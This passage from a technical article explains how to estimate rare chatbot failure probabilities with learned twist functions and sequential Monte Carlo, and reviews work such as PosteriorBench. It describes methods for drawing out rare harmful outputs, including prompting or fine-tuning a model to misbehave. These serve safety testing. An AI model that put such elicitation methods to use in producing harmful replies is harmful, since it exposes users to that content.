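The estimate is still correct on average, as it is with any intermediate targets. In the product of a path's incremental weights, every intermediate twist value appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so it cancels, and the last numerator is always the true potential. For the path O, O, D, the three weights are 0.01099, 10.99 and 0.2, and their product is 0.0242. For D, D, D, they are 0.01099, 0.5005 and 0.01, and their product is 0.000055. Averaging the products over all paths, weighted by each path's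 probability under the proposal, gives 0.000346 again.

A single sample, however, gives 0.000055 nine times out of ten, about a sixth of the true value. Fewer than one in a hundred samples follow O, O, D, and each of those gives an estimate 70 times too high. The table compares several twists, using independent samples without resampling. Every row except the first uses the true potential as the twist for turn 3.

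| Twist for turns 1 and 2 | Chance of drifting at turn 1 | Samples for a relative error of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive Monte Carlo) | 1% | 5,680 |
| The same value for every prefix | 1% | 1,180 |
| Drifted rated 1,000 times as dangerous | 91% | 3,960 |
| Drifted rated 100 times as dangerous | 50% | 67 |
| Optimal | 15% | 1 |

A twist can be off by a factor of several and still be very useful, as the row with 67 samples shows. But the twist with a factor of 1,000 is worse than one that doesn't distinguish between prefixes at all. It correctly ranks which conversations are more dangerous, but it exaggerates the difference so much that the sampler draws too few samples from the main route to failure.

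Small errors can also add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the goal is to produce strings with no c. The approximate twist is correct except that it is slightly too high after every a. If the sampler follows the induced proposal without weights, its output moves away from the correct distribution as the strings get longer, until the two barely overlap. With an error of 10 percent, strings of 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 a's on average instead of the correct 5,000, while the natural variation is about 50.

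Weights correct for this, but the number of samples needed depends heavily on resampling. For the 10,000-letter strings, importance sampling with the induced proposal would need about 700 billion samples for a relative error of 10 percent, while sequential Monte Carlo with the same twist would need about 4,550 particles. These figures follow from the variance formulas, and a real twist network's errors will be less regular.

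Rohatgi and colleagues also find that some errors don't accumulate. If a twist satisfies the recursion exactly for a slightly wrong potential, the error from following it is no larger at the end of a long text than the error in the potential. In another of their examples, the twist is correct but arrives one step late, so it doesn't help the induced proposal choose the current token. Sequential Monte Carlo could still use this twist, since resampling one step late can remove a prefix whose last token was a bad choice.

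The optimal twist's value at the start of the conversation is p, but reporting the twist network's value there instead of sampling generally gives a biased estimate, because it omits the weights that correct for errors in the twist. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) does something similar for random processes in continuous time, where weights can behave badly over long simulations. Suppose the twist after turn 1 is correct for drifted conversations, at 0.0051, but too low for ordinary ones, at a thousandth of that value. Averaging it over the first turn gives 0.000056, about a sixth of p, and more samples would not change that.

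### Why a harm score is a poor twist

Many existing classifiers score how unsafe an unfinished text is, but most of them don't predict whether a failure will follow, as a twist must. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates, at each position in a reply, the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. Its training labels depend on the onset, the first character of the earliest passage that makes the reply unsafe. For example, a reply might begin with a refusal, add "but here is how it is generally done", and then give a dangerous procedure. The onset is where the procedure starts, so everything before it is labeled safe. These labels suit a filter that decides what a user may see, whereas a good twist would already be high at the word "but", before the procedure starts.

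A harm score can also be high when the chance of failure is low. For example, a user may ask an alarming question, and the chatbot may start a reply that is full of alarming words but clearly heading toward a warning. Once a failure has occurred, the two measures agree if the judge flags any conversation containing harmful text, because nothing that follows can undo the failure.

*AERIC* (2026) comes closer to forecasting failure. It presents a monitor for implicit harm, such as a polite, supportive reply that moves toward unsafe medical advice. One of the monitor's three components predicts whether harmful text will begin within a fixed number of tokens. In training, a prefix is labeled negative if the harm begins later than that, whereas a twist function must account for failure at any point up to the end of the conversation.

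A language model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing, can contain information about the outcome before the text shows it. *ForeSight* (2026) trains a classifier to predict from the hidden states after the first token whether the finished reply will be harmful. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A linear classifier on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) of 76 to 88 percent. Classifiers given only the text did much worse.

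These results are encouraging, but they mostly show that hidden states can separate risky prompts from safe ones. All particles that start from one fixed prompt have nearly the same hidden state at the first token, so the algorithm could not use the classifier to choose which ones to copy. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for rare failures. In the drift example, a classifier that labels every prefix "safe" is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The twist needs to approximate the ratio between 0.0051 and 0.000298, and both numbers are far below any threshold for flagging a failure.

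Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal directly, using a related method called weighted ensemble sampling. This method always draws from the base model, sorts prefixes into groups at regular intervals, and gives each group about the same number of samples. They estimated how often a small model turns a children's story opening into a toxic story. For one opening, where the probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, grouping by the toxicity score of the text so far was only 0.38 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo. Three versions that grouped by hidden states early on and by the toxicity score later were 1.0 to 2.2 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo. They attribute this to short prefixes rarely containing anything toxic, which makes early scores much alike even for stories that will end very differently.

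The gain is modest and was measured on a single opening with a very small model. But the method only has to group prefixes that have similar chances of leading to the failure, which is easier than giving each one a number. A twist-induced proposal needs more than the right groups, because it uses the numbers to decide how often to take each step.

### Reward models and value functions

A reward model is a network that scores finished replies, usually to train a chatbot toward answers that people prefer. Because it scores only finished replies, it corresponds to the potential rather than the twist. The 2025 paper on undesirable outputs uses a reward model to define a potential that is large when the reward is low. It then uses a version of a twist-learning method to train a proposal to find low-reward outputs.

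Process reward models score partial answers, mostly in mathematics, and Golowich and colleagues treat them as approximate twists. In their mathematics experiments, resampling with such a model beat picking the best of 32 complete answers on most problems. However, models closer to the ideal twist did not give better results, and often gave worse ones. A score that pushes too hard toward promising answers can help someone find a correct one, but it makes the weights more uneven when a tester wants to estimate a probability. Success at finding answers is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will make a good twist.

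A twist is most closely related to the value function in reinforcement learning, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from its current position. If the potential is the reward and the base model is the agent, the optimal twist is that agent's value function. Its recursion is the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that can follow. Unlike in most reinforcement learning, the agent stays fixed, because the tester wants to know how the chatbot behaves as it is.

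Many textbooks use "value function" for the reward under the best possible choices instead of the agent's actual ones. Rohatgi and colleagues warn against confusing the two meanings. In the drift example, the best possible result is a potential of 0.02 from every position before the last turn, because an ordinary conversation can still drift. A twist with the same value at all of those positions carries no information. The same would hold for most chatbots, because almost any prefix has some very unlikely continuation that leads to a failure.

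Soft reinforcement learning lies between these two. It rewards an agent for good results but charges it for departing from a reference model, here the base distribution p₀. With a setting β that controls how cheap departures are, the agent maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(q ‖ p₀)

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's distribution q is from p₀. Zhao and colleagues show that if the potential has the form φ = exp(βr) for a reward r, then the logarithm of the optimal twist, divided by β, is the value function of this problem. The twist plays the part of the critic, which predicts results, and the proposal that of the actor, which chooses steps.

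For the drift example, let β = 1 and let the reward be the logarithm of the potential. The reward is −3.91 for a conversation that ends in D and minus infinity for one that ends in O, so the best agent always ends in D. Its divergence from the base distribution is 4.06, and subtracting this from the reward gives a maximum of −7.97, the logarithm of 0.000346. The agent that achieves this maximum is the zero-variance proposal. Training a copy of the chatbot to fail, with the right penalty for diverging from the original, would therefore approach the same proposal that the optimal twists induce.

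## Learning a twist function when failures are scarce

Several training losses can be used to learn a twist from sampled text, but all of them depend on failures or some substitute for failures. When p is small, ordinary samples contain almost no failures.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues introduced a loss called contrastive twist learning (CTL). Write σ for the distribution of failing conversations, p₀(x)φ(x)/p, and σ(x₁:ₜ) for the distribution of their prefixes of length t. A twist network defines its own distribution over these prefixes:

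πₜ(x₁:ₜ) = p₀(x₁:ₜ) ψₜ(x₁:ₜ) / Zₜ

where Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the optimal twist, the two distributions are the same. CTL minimizes the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between them over all lengths:

L = Σₜ KL(σ(x₁:ₜ) ‖ πₜ(x₁:ₜ))

Each term is the average of log(σ/πₜ) over the prefixes of failures. It becomes very large if πₜ assigns almost no probability to the prefixes of many failures. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the divergence for that reason, hoping that a poorly trained twist at an early step would be less likely to discard prefixes that lead to failure.

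The divergence depends on the network in two places. One is −log ψₜ, averaged over the prefixes of failures, and the other is log Zₜ. The gradient of log Zₜ with respect to the network's parameters equals the average gradient of log ψₜ under the network's own distribution πₜ. At each length, gradient descent therefore moves the parameters in the direction

E_σ[∇ log ψₜ(x₁:ₜ)] − E_πₜ[∇ log ψₜ(x₁:ₜ)]

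where E is an average over the distribution in the subscript. The positive term raises the twist on prefixes of real failures. The negative term lowers it on prefixes that the network currently favors. They cancel when the two distributions match.

In the drift example, 14.7 percent of failing conversations have drifted after turn 1, compared with 1 percent of all conversations. If the network starts with the same twist for every prefix, the gradient for the drifted state is 0.147 − 0.01 = 0.137, so training raises its twist. If the network instead assigns drifted conversations a twist 1,000 times that of the others, they make up 91 percent of π₁. The gradient is then 0.147 − 0.91 = −0.763, so training lowers the twist. Training settles when the twist for drifted conversations is about 17 times that for the others, which is the optimal ratio.

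The loss also ranks the twists from the earlier comparison in the same order as their sample sizes. It is 0 for the optimal twist (sample size 1), 0.34 when the network rates drifted conversations 100 times as dangerous (67), 1.41 when it gives every prefix the same value (1,180), and 2.58 when it rates drifted conversations 1,000 times as dangerous (3,960).

The negative term is easy to estimate without a judge. The trainer draws prefixes from a proposal q, such as the base model or the twist-induced proposal, and weights each one by p₀ψₜ/q.

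The positive term needs failed conversations. If failures are common enough, the trainer can sample conversations from the base distribution and keep only the failures, which gives exact samples from σ. Cutting a failed conversation off after any turn t gives a positive example for ψₜ.

When failures are too rare for this, Zhao and colleagues use approximate positive samples. They generate K finished texts with the current twists and weight each one by p₀φ/q, so the weight depends on the judge's verdict on the whole text. They use the same K weights for every prefix length. But if φ can only be 0 or 1 and none of the K texts fails, every weight is zero, and the batch gives no information about where the failures are.

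Only certain tasks also allow exact positive samples without any search. In infilling, the model must write text that leads into a given ending. Zhao and colleagues sampled a longer text from the model, treated its last 10 tokens as the required ending, and used the 15 tokens before them as an exact sample for that ending. The sampled text determines the ending, so this method can't produce examples of a particular rare failure.

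### Three other losses

Zhao and colleagues compared CTL with three losses adapted from earlier work on particle filters, reinforcement learning and controlled text generation.

| Loss | What the network learns | Training samples | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | To reproduce the distribution of failure prefixes | Prefixes of failures, and weighted prefixes from a proposal | ψ*, up to a constant |
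| Soft Q-learning | To make each twist value equal the average of the values one step later | Prefixes from any source, with final scores | ψ* |
| SIXO | To tell prefixes of failures from ordinary prefixes | Equal weight on both kinds | ψ*/p |
| FUDGE | To predict whether the base model's continuation will fail | Prefixes with ordinary continuations and their verdicts | ψ* |

Soft Q-learning turns the recursion for the optimal twist into a squared error between log ψₜ and log Σ p₀ψₜ₊₁, or between log ψ_T and log φ at the last step. Information about the verdict therefore moves backward through the text one step at a time. Because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, the loss can't use a plain yes-or-no verdict and needs a graded score, or a small positive number in place of 0.

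SIXO trains a classifier whose learned odds are the ratio of a prefix's frequency among failures to its frequency overall. After turn 1 of the drift example, this ratio is 14.7 for a drifted conversation and 0.86 for an ordinary one. FUDGE trains on labeled continuations from the base model, so at a failure rate of p = 10⁻⁵, only about one label in 100,000 would be positive.

### Toxic stories

Zhao and colleagues reported the first results for learned twists in sequential Monte Carlo with language models. Their main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, with the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". A separate classifier judged whether the finished story was toxic.

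In one experiment, a story counted as toxic only if the classifier gave it a more than 99 percent probability of being toxic. Finding one such story by ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally found none. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same proposal and a CTL twist eventually gave accurate estimates of the probability of such a story, but it needed many particles. Using the twist-induced proposal reduced the number needed by orders of magnitude.

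With that proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt, as expected with a good twist, which makes the incremental weights nearly equal.

The second experiment compared the losses by measuring the KL divergence, in both directions, between the true distribution of toxic stories σ and the distribution q of single samples from each trained proposal. Two further methods train a copy of the model as the proposal, without a twist. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes KL(σ ‖ q), and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, minimizes KL(q ‖ σ).

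| Method | KL(q ‖ σ) | KL(σ ‖ q) | Minimum samples for a relative error of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.11 | 1.07 | 190 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 310 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 620 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 640 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 210 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 270 |

The last column follows from an inequality: the squared relative error of one importance sample is at least e^KL(σ ‖ q) − 1. Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this inequality in *Foresight*, a paper on molecular simulation unrelated to the ForeSight classifier described earlier. The column's figures are lower bounds, and the true requirements could be much higher.

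CTL did best of the four twist losses on this task and on generating one-star product reviews with GPT-2 Medium. However, its lead over DPG on toxic stories was small. In the infilling task, DPG was clearly the best, and SIXO was slightly better than CTL. Zhao and colleagues concluded that DPG may be preferable when exact positive samples are available, and CTL when they are only approximate.

The comparison also had an advantage that a tester may not have, because its potential was the classifier's probability that a story is toxic rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Every story then has a weight above zero, so training can begin by favoring a story that scores 0.01 over one that scores 0.001, long before any toxic story appears.

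The finding about resampling probably doesn't extend to long conversations. Fan and colleagues show why with the same inequality. Without resampling, the bound on the squared relative error grows like e^κ, where κ is the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the proposal. If the sampler resamples after each of L blocks and the divergence divides evenly among them, the corresponding bound for large numbers of particles is L(e^(κ/L) − 1), plus a term for errors in the twist. For CTL, where κ is 1.07, ten blocks would only reduce the bound from 1.9 to 1.1. If κ were 20, twenty blocks would reduce it from about 500 million to 34.

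In their simulation of a physical field separating into two phases, the learned proposal was accurate enough on its own. But in their simulation of a small molecule over 16,000 steps, the proposal's weights became too uneven, so they needed to resample using the learned twist.

### Results from another group

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues ran twisted sequential Monte Carlo as a baseline for their weighted ensemble method. The reference probability for the story opening described earlier was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and the baseline's estimates averaged 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, each with a budget of 14,336 samples. About 45 percent of its samples were toxic, so the twist had learned to find toxic stories.

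The individual estimates were still poor, with a standard deviation of 4.31 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the probability being estimated. Naive Monte Carlo with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, although it would return zero in about 84 percent of runs. Forty runs are too few to measure such a large spread precisely, since one or two extreme estimates can account for most of it. But the result shows how a proposal can produce failures almost half the time and still estimate their probability no better than naive Monte Carlo.

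The results were worse for harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B. In five runs of 1,024 samples per category, the method estimated the probability of harmful disinformation at 1.2 percent, against a reference value of 2.6 percent. For hate and harassment, the estimate was 0.8 percent and the reference 3.8 percent. In both cases the guided sampler produced harmful replies less often than the unguided model. For illegal goods, where the reference probability was 0.25 percent, it produced none. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained about 13 harmful replies across the five runs.

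These are small tests by a group presenting a competing method, and better tuning might have helped. But although none of the three failures was especially rare, a few hundred sampled replies would have included only a handful of positive examples for training a twist, and a poor twist can steer the sampler away from the failures.

### The circularity objection

Yang and colleagues argue that this problem is fundamental. They raise it while explaining why their own method, Iterative Unalignment, trains its proposal with a separate signal. Their argument runs as follows:

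1. The ideal guide for a search is the optimal twist.
2. Computing it exactly is infeasible. Even for GPT-2 Small, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens.
3. Its value at the empty prefix is p, so computing it would already solve the estimation problem.
4. The alternative is to learn an approximation from sampled texts, where failures supply the direct evidence of which prefixes are dangerous.
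5. Ordinary sampling produces only one failure per 1/p texts on average.

Learning the twist is therefore itself a difficult rare-event problem. Yang and colleagues likewise note that training CTL depends on samples that fail when the judge outputs only yes or no.

The third premise is true, but it rules out only a perfect twist. The drift example showed that a twist with roughly correct ratios can still save most of the samples, and CTL doesn't try to learn the overall scale.

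The fourth and fifth premises are harder to answer, because the failures collected for training already provide an estimate of p. If a twist needs 100 failures to train and p is 10⁻⁵, the tester has to generate about ten million conversations. Counting the failures among them already estimates p to within about 10 percent, so the tester doesn't need the twist.

Training could still save work if, say, ten failures were enough to train a good twist. Collecting them would take about a million conversations instead of ten million, and the final estimate might add only a few hundred more. But ten failures can easily miss some kinds of failure. If one kind accounts for a tenth of p, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten belongs to it. The twist may then learn to avoid that kind, and most estimates will be too low.

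CTL can also generate its own training data. As the twist improves, the guided sampler produces more failures, which become new positive examples. This removes the fifth premise once training is under way. But the first failures must still come from elsewhere, and the sampler will mostly find more failures of the kinds already in the training data.

Fan and colleagues describe the same obstacle in simulations of molecules, where forward runs contain almost no successful paths. They instead start at the rare state and let the molecule relax back to its normal state. If the process is reversible, meaning that each step is as likely forward as backward in equilibrium, these paths read in reverse are exact samples of how the rare event occurs. This method is not available for a chatbot, because a language model only adds tokens and cannot be run from a dangerous reply back to the prompt.

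### A signal before the first failure

One reply to the objection is to use a judge that gives graded scores, as in the toxic-story comparison. Even when the failure is yes-or-no, the tester can train the twist on the graded scores and apply the yes-or-no verdict at the last step of sequential Monte Carlo. The estimate is then still unbiased for the probability of the actual failure.

This works only if the scores of harmless texts show how close they are to a failure. Toxicity is a good case, since an unkind story is plausibly closer to a toxic one than a story about a picnic is. Yang and colleagues give a harder example, an agent that deletes important data through some combination of tool calls. A judge could easily tell whether the data is gone, but it is unclear how its scores should distinguish among the many runs in which nothing was deleted.

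Their own method also depends on this condition. It trains without failures by using a differentiable substitute for the event, which someone has to design. The objection therefore applies to learning from yes-or-no verdicts alone, not to twists in particular.

A related approach uses a series of progressively rarer events, as multilevel splitting does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a version in which the algorithm chooses each threshold from the scores it has observed and randomly alters the copied samples so that they differ.

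Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng (August 2026) combined this idea with learned twists in a method called Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as using a classifier's score as a curriculum, with CTL training toward samples with progressively higher scores.

Learning the twist level by level could take far fewer samples than collecting failures directly. Suppose p is 10⁻⁵ and, as in the earlier splitting example, one text in ten passes each of five levels. If the twist learned at one level lets one sample in ten reach the next, 1,000 samples per level give 100 positive examples at each level. The five levels then take 5,000 samples in total, while collecting 100 failures directly would take ten million. The method would need more computation in practice, because each level also requires training and fewer samples will pass if the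 twist is imperfect.

The saving depends on the score guiding training toward all the important kinds of failure. Imagine a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in two ways. Some dangerous replies are reckless throughout, and slightly reckless replies get intermediate scores. Other dangerous replies are careful and correct except for one wrong dose. If the classifier gives almost all careful replies a low score, the intermediate levels will contain mostly reckless ones. Each round of training then makes careful replies rarer in the samples, including those with the wrong dose. The final estimate would still be unbiased, but a typical run could miss the wrong-dose failures completely.

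An accurate estimate on a few test events might not reveal this. Xun and colleagues note that the evaluation of the multilevel method mainly measured the error in the estimated probability and did not measure how closely the method's samples matched the true distribution of failures. Liu and colleagues' October comparison doesn't settle this either, because its twisted baseline is the original method from 2024.

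In *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) change the base model instead. They found that when high-reward texts are very different from those the base model usually generates, a moderately sized twist network often fails to produce particles that represent the target. They therefore use self-distillation, which generally means training a model on its own outputs, to refine the base model in rounds, and they learn the twist for the refined model. This substantially improved the samples, even with a very simple twist network and few particles.

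They aimed to generate text that meets certain constraints, and estimating a probability adds a complication. Suppose the original chatbot fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the refined one with probability 0.01. Failures are then common enough to train a twist, but an estimate that treats the refined model as the base distribution would converge to 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁵. The tester has to use the refined model only as part of the proposal and keep the original model's probabilities in the numerator of every weight. Any kind of failure that the refinement has made rarer will then carry a large weight. The first round also needs some signal to learn from, so self-distillation works better as an addition to graded scores than as a replacement.

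### A test with yes-or-no labels

PosteriorBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests methods without a graded signal. Xun and colleagues wanted to know how little compute a method needs to build a sampler whose outputs resemble a model's real failures. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chatbot, and 20 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For each message they generated 50 million replies of at most 50 tokens, one billion in all.

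The researchers then used simple text rules to check every reply for seven behaviors, such as containing a swear word, switching into Chinese, or mentioning goblins. These are harmless stand-ins for serious failures, but a computer can check for them exactly and with almost no computation. The benchmark has 21 combinations of message and behavior, with probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. For each combination, the researchers held back 250 real examples to score the samplers.

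Each method could sample replies from the model and check whether each one showed the behavior, but received no other score. At least 10 percent of the replies from its finished sampler had to show the behavior. The benchmark then measured the KL divergence in both directions between those replies and the model's own replies that showed the behavior. It also counted how many times the method had run a model to build the sampler.

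The baseline was supervised fine-tuning, which samples replies from the original model, keeps those that show the behavior, and trains a copy of the model on them. CTL did no better than this baseline. At small budgets, all the training methods mostly failed to reach the 10 percent threshold. At larger budgets, CTL and the other published training methods had higher divergences than fine-tuning did with the same budget, except GFlowNet, which had a slightly lower divergence in one direction at its largest budget.

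As Yang and colleagues' argument predicts, most of the high divergences came from failed runs on the rarest tasks, where the methods found few positive examples to learn from. CTL and several other methods draw training samples from the sampler they are improving, which should produce more positives as training goes on. But this gave them no advantage over collecting positives from the original model.

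On one of the tasks, the baseline itself would save few model runs. The prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the behavior was profanity, with a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. One fine-tuned sampler took about 3.7 million model runs to build. At this probability, that many replies would contain about 200 profane ones, enough to estimate p by counting with a relative error of about 7 percent. The sampler still had a divergence of 3.1 from the real examples. By the inequality above, importance sampling with it would need at least 2,100 more samples for a relative error of 10 percent, which is larger than the error from counting alone.

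The result for CTL is compatible with its earlier success on toxic stories. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on exact positive samples worked as well as CTL or better. They judged fine-tuning less efficient, but as Xun and colleagues point out, they compared it only with a version of CTL that received graded scores. When both methods have only yes-or-no labels, CTL loses the signal that let it learn before the first failure.

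PosteriorBench tests the twist-induced proposal without resampling, because it requires the exact probability of each generated reply, which can't be computed for a full run of sequential Monte Carlo with resampling. Resampling could therefore make CTL's twists more useful than the benchmark suggests. The difference is probably small for 50-token replies if the twist is good, but a twist trained on very few positives may well be bad enough for resampling to matter.

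Xun and colleagues excluded Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC because it requires continuous scores. They argue that most unwanted behaviors are either present or absent, and that a graded signal has to be designed carefully for each one, so results that depend on it may not carry over to realistic cases. That seems right for an agent that either attacks a website or doesn't. It is less convincing for harmful advice or harassment, where many judges already return a graded score. For those failures, the multilevel method might do much better than CTL did here, but the benchmark didn't test it.

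The researchers also tested two behaviors that only a language model could judge, in replies of up to 2,048 tokens: directly encouraging the user to commit suicide and falsely claiming to have a body. Their probabilities were 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, well within the range of the main benchmark, but every method they tried did worse than on that benchmark. One reason is that the divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply. A conversation is longer still, so a twist for conversations would have to be more accurate at each token to keep the total divergence the same.

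### Failures from elsewhere

CTL can use positive examples sampled from any proposal, not just the original model, as long as their weights correct for the choice of proposal. A tester could therefore tell the chatbot to misbehave and train the twist on its replies. Such examples take little compute to produce. For the same profanity task, a method that chose among system prompts written by a language model needed only about 19,000 model runs.

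The prompted model's replies were very different from the real failures, however. The original model swore in an otherwise normal explanation of the phrase, while the prompted model produced a string of abuse that didn't answer the question. The divergence from the real examples was at least 25, which would make the weights so uneven that one or two replies would dominate each training batch. Leaving the weights out would give a smoother signal, but the twist would then learn to recognize the wrong kind of failure. Xun and colleagues list as an open problem how to train on such easily generated examples while keeping the sampler faithful to the real failures.

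A long training run can also be worthwhile if the tester uses the resulting twist many times. Fan and colleagues trained one model that works for many starting points of the same molecule, and its estimates are unbiased for each of them. A chatbot developer might similarly train a twist on one set of prompts, or on an older model that fails more often, and use it to test the next version. If the old twist fits the new model badly, the estimates become noisier but remain unbiased. PosteriorBench doesn't measure this benefit, since it builds a separate sampler for each task and counts all of the training compute toward that task.

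## What an unbiased estimate guarantees and what it does not

A twist function trained on too few failures, or on the failures of an older model, still gives an unbiased estimate. A short proof shows why this is so, which mistakes would bias the estimate, and why a single run can be far from the true value even without those mistakes.

### Why the estimate is right on average

The proof follows one quantity through the run, which we can call the balance. Golowich and colleagues use it for the case in which the base model is the proposal, and the same steps work for any proposal. After the resampling at step t, the balance is

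Bₜ = (product of the average weights so far) × (average of ψ*ₜ/ψₜ over the particles)

where ψ* is the optimal twist, the true chance of failure from a given prefix, and ψ is the approximate twist in use. Before the first step there are no weights, ψ₀ is 1 and ψ*₀ is p, so the balance is p. At the last step φ takes the place of both twists, so the ratio is 1 and the balance is the product of the average weights, which is the estimate p̂. In between, the balance moves at random, but neither extending the particles nor resampling them changes its expected value.

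When a particle draws its next step from q, its weight is (p₀/q) × (ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁) and its new ratio is ψ*ₜ/ψₜ. Multiplying the two gives

(p₀/q) × ψ*ₜ/ψₜ₋₁

so the new twist value has already canceled. Averaging over the possible draws from q cancels q as well and leaves Σ p₀ψ*ₜ divided by ψₜ₋₁. By the recursion for the optimal twist, that sum is ψ*ₜ₋₁. On average, then, the weight times the new ratio equals the ratio the particle had before.

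Resampling gives a particle with weight w an average of w/w̄ copies, where w̄ is the average weight. The same step multiplies the running product by w̄, which cancels the division by w̄.

We can check this with the drift example and its badly exaggerated twist, which is 1 for a drifted conversation and 0.001 for an ordinary one. With the base distribution as the proposal, a drifted particle gets weight 1 and ratio 0.0051, and an ordinary one gets weight 0.001 and ratio 0.298. Multiplying each weight by its ratio gives the optimal twist values, 0.0051 and 0.000298. Their average over the first turn is 0.01 × 0.0051 + 0.99 × 0.000298 = 0.000346, which is p.

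The expected balance therefore equals p at every step (the balance is what mathematicians call a martingale), so p̂ is unbiased. This holds for any number of particles and does not depend on how accurate the twist is.

### What the proof requires

Fan and colleagues state the conditions for their version of the method. The proposal must be able to produce every step that the base process can. The twists must be positive and fixed independently of the particles. The average number of copies of each particle must be proportional to its weight. Systematic resampling and independent draws both meet this last condition, but keeping only the better half of the particles does not.

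A tester can easily bias the estimate by setting the twist to zero where failure is still possible. To save compute, for example, they might do this for every prefix in which the chatbot has already refused. If a tenth of all failures come after a refusal, the estimate converges to 0.9p instead of p as the number of particles grows. A small positive twist restores unbiasedness, but the few of these prefixes that survive resampling and then lead to failure will carry large weights.

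Truncated sampling can cause a similar error. Many chatbots use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a set share of the total probability. Suppose the drift in the example depended on a single token with probability 0.01. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove that token, so the chatbot would never fail. If the deployed chatbot samples without truncation but the tester's proposal truncates, the estimate is 0 instead of 0.000346. If the deployed chatbot truncates but the tester uses untruncated probabilities in the weights, the estimate averages 0.000346 even though the chatbot cannot fail. The proposal may be broader than the deployed distribution, but the numerator of each weight has to be the deployed chatbot's probability after any truncation, including zeros for the tokens it removes.

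The average also has to include every run, even those that return zero because no particle failed. Discarding these runs as malfunctions and trying again makes the average too high, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

### Choices made during a run

Some versions of the algorithm adapt to the particles they have drawn. Salomone, South and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo*, warn that adaptive choices, such as resampling only when some criterion is met, do not necessarily preserve unbiasedness.

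*Graphical model inference* (2019) proves that the estimate stays unbiased when a low effective sample size triggers resampling. The proof treats a skipped step as a resampling in which all particles have equal chances and a low-variance scheme copies each exactly once. *Some Contributions to Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Option Pricing* (2016) proves the same for adaptive resampling with independent draws. The decision to resample or skip depends only on particles that already exist, and neither option changes the expected balance.

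The tester could also adjust ψₜ after seeing the particles at step t, as long as the next weight's denominator uses the adjusted value too, because that value then cancels. So requiring the twists to be independent of the particles is stricter than necessary here.

Training the twist on the finished particles and then recalculating the same run's estimate biases that estimate. In the four-particle example, resampling makes an average of 2.5 copies of prefix a and half a copy of each of the other three. Suppose the retrained twist rates all four prefixes equally. The new weights would be right if resampling made an average of one copy of each prefix, but it has already used the old weights. On average, failures that descend from a would count 2.5 times as much as they should, and all others half as much. The tester should freeze the retrained twist and start again with fresh particles. For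 adaptive choices in general, Salomone and colleagues suggest running the algorithm once adaptively, saving the choices, and running it again with those choices fixed.

Unbiasedness is more delicate in adaptive multilevel splitting, where the algorithm repeatedly removes the paths that have made the least progress and replaces them with branches of the others, so the particles determine each level. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that the estimate can be unbiased for any measure of progress and any number of paths. But this depends on details such as how the algorithm treats tied paths and exactly where it branches a copied path. In one of their tests, with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, an incorrect version averaged 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Ties would be common with a judge that scores conversations from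 1 to 10. The tester can avoid this problem by using the levels only to train a twist and then estimating p in a separate run.

Deciding when to stop is also an adaptive choice. Fan and colleagues note that stopping once the estimated error falls below a target introduces a small bias. In extreme cases, the bias from adaptive stopping can be large. Suppose a tester samples ordinary conversations until the first failure, at conversation n, and reports 1/n as the estimate of the failure probability p. The average of this estimate is p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is about 14 times the true value when p is 10⁻⁶.

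### Right on average, wrong in most runs

Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and a tester runs 1,000 particles with the base distribution as the proposal and a twist that is the same for every prefix. With probability 99.9 percent, no particle fails and the estimate is zero. In nearly all of the remaining runs, exactly one particle fails and the estimate is 0.001, a thousand times too high. The average over all runs is 10⁻⁶, as the proof shows, but each run returns either zero or at least 0.001.

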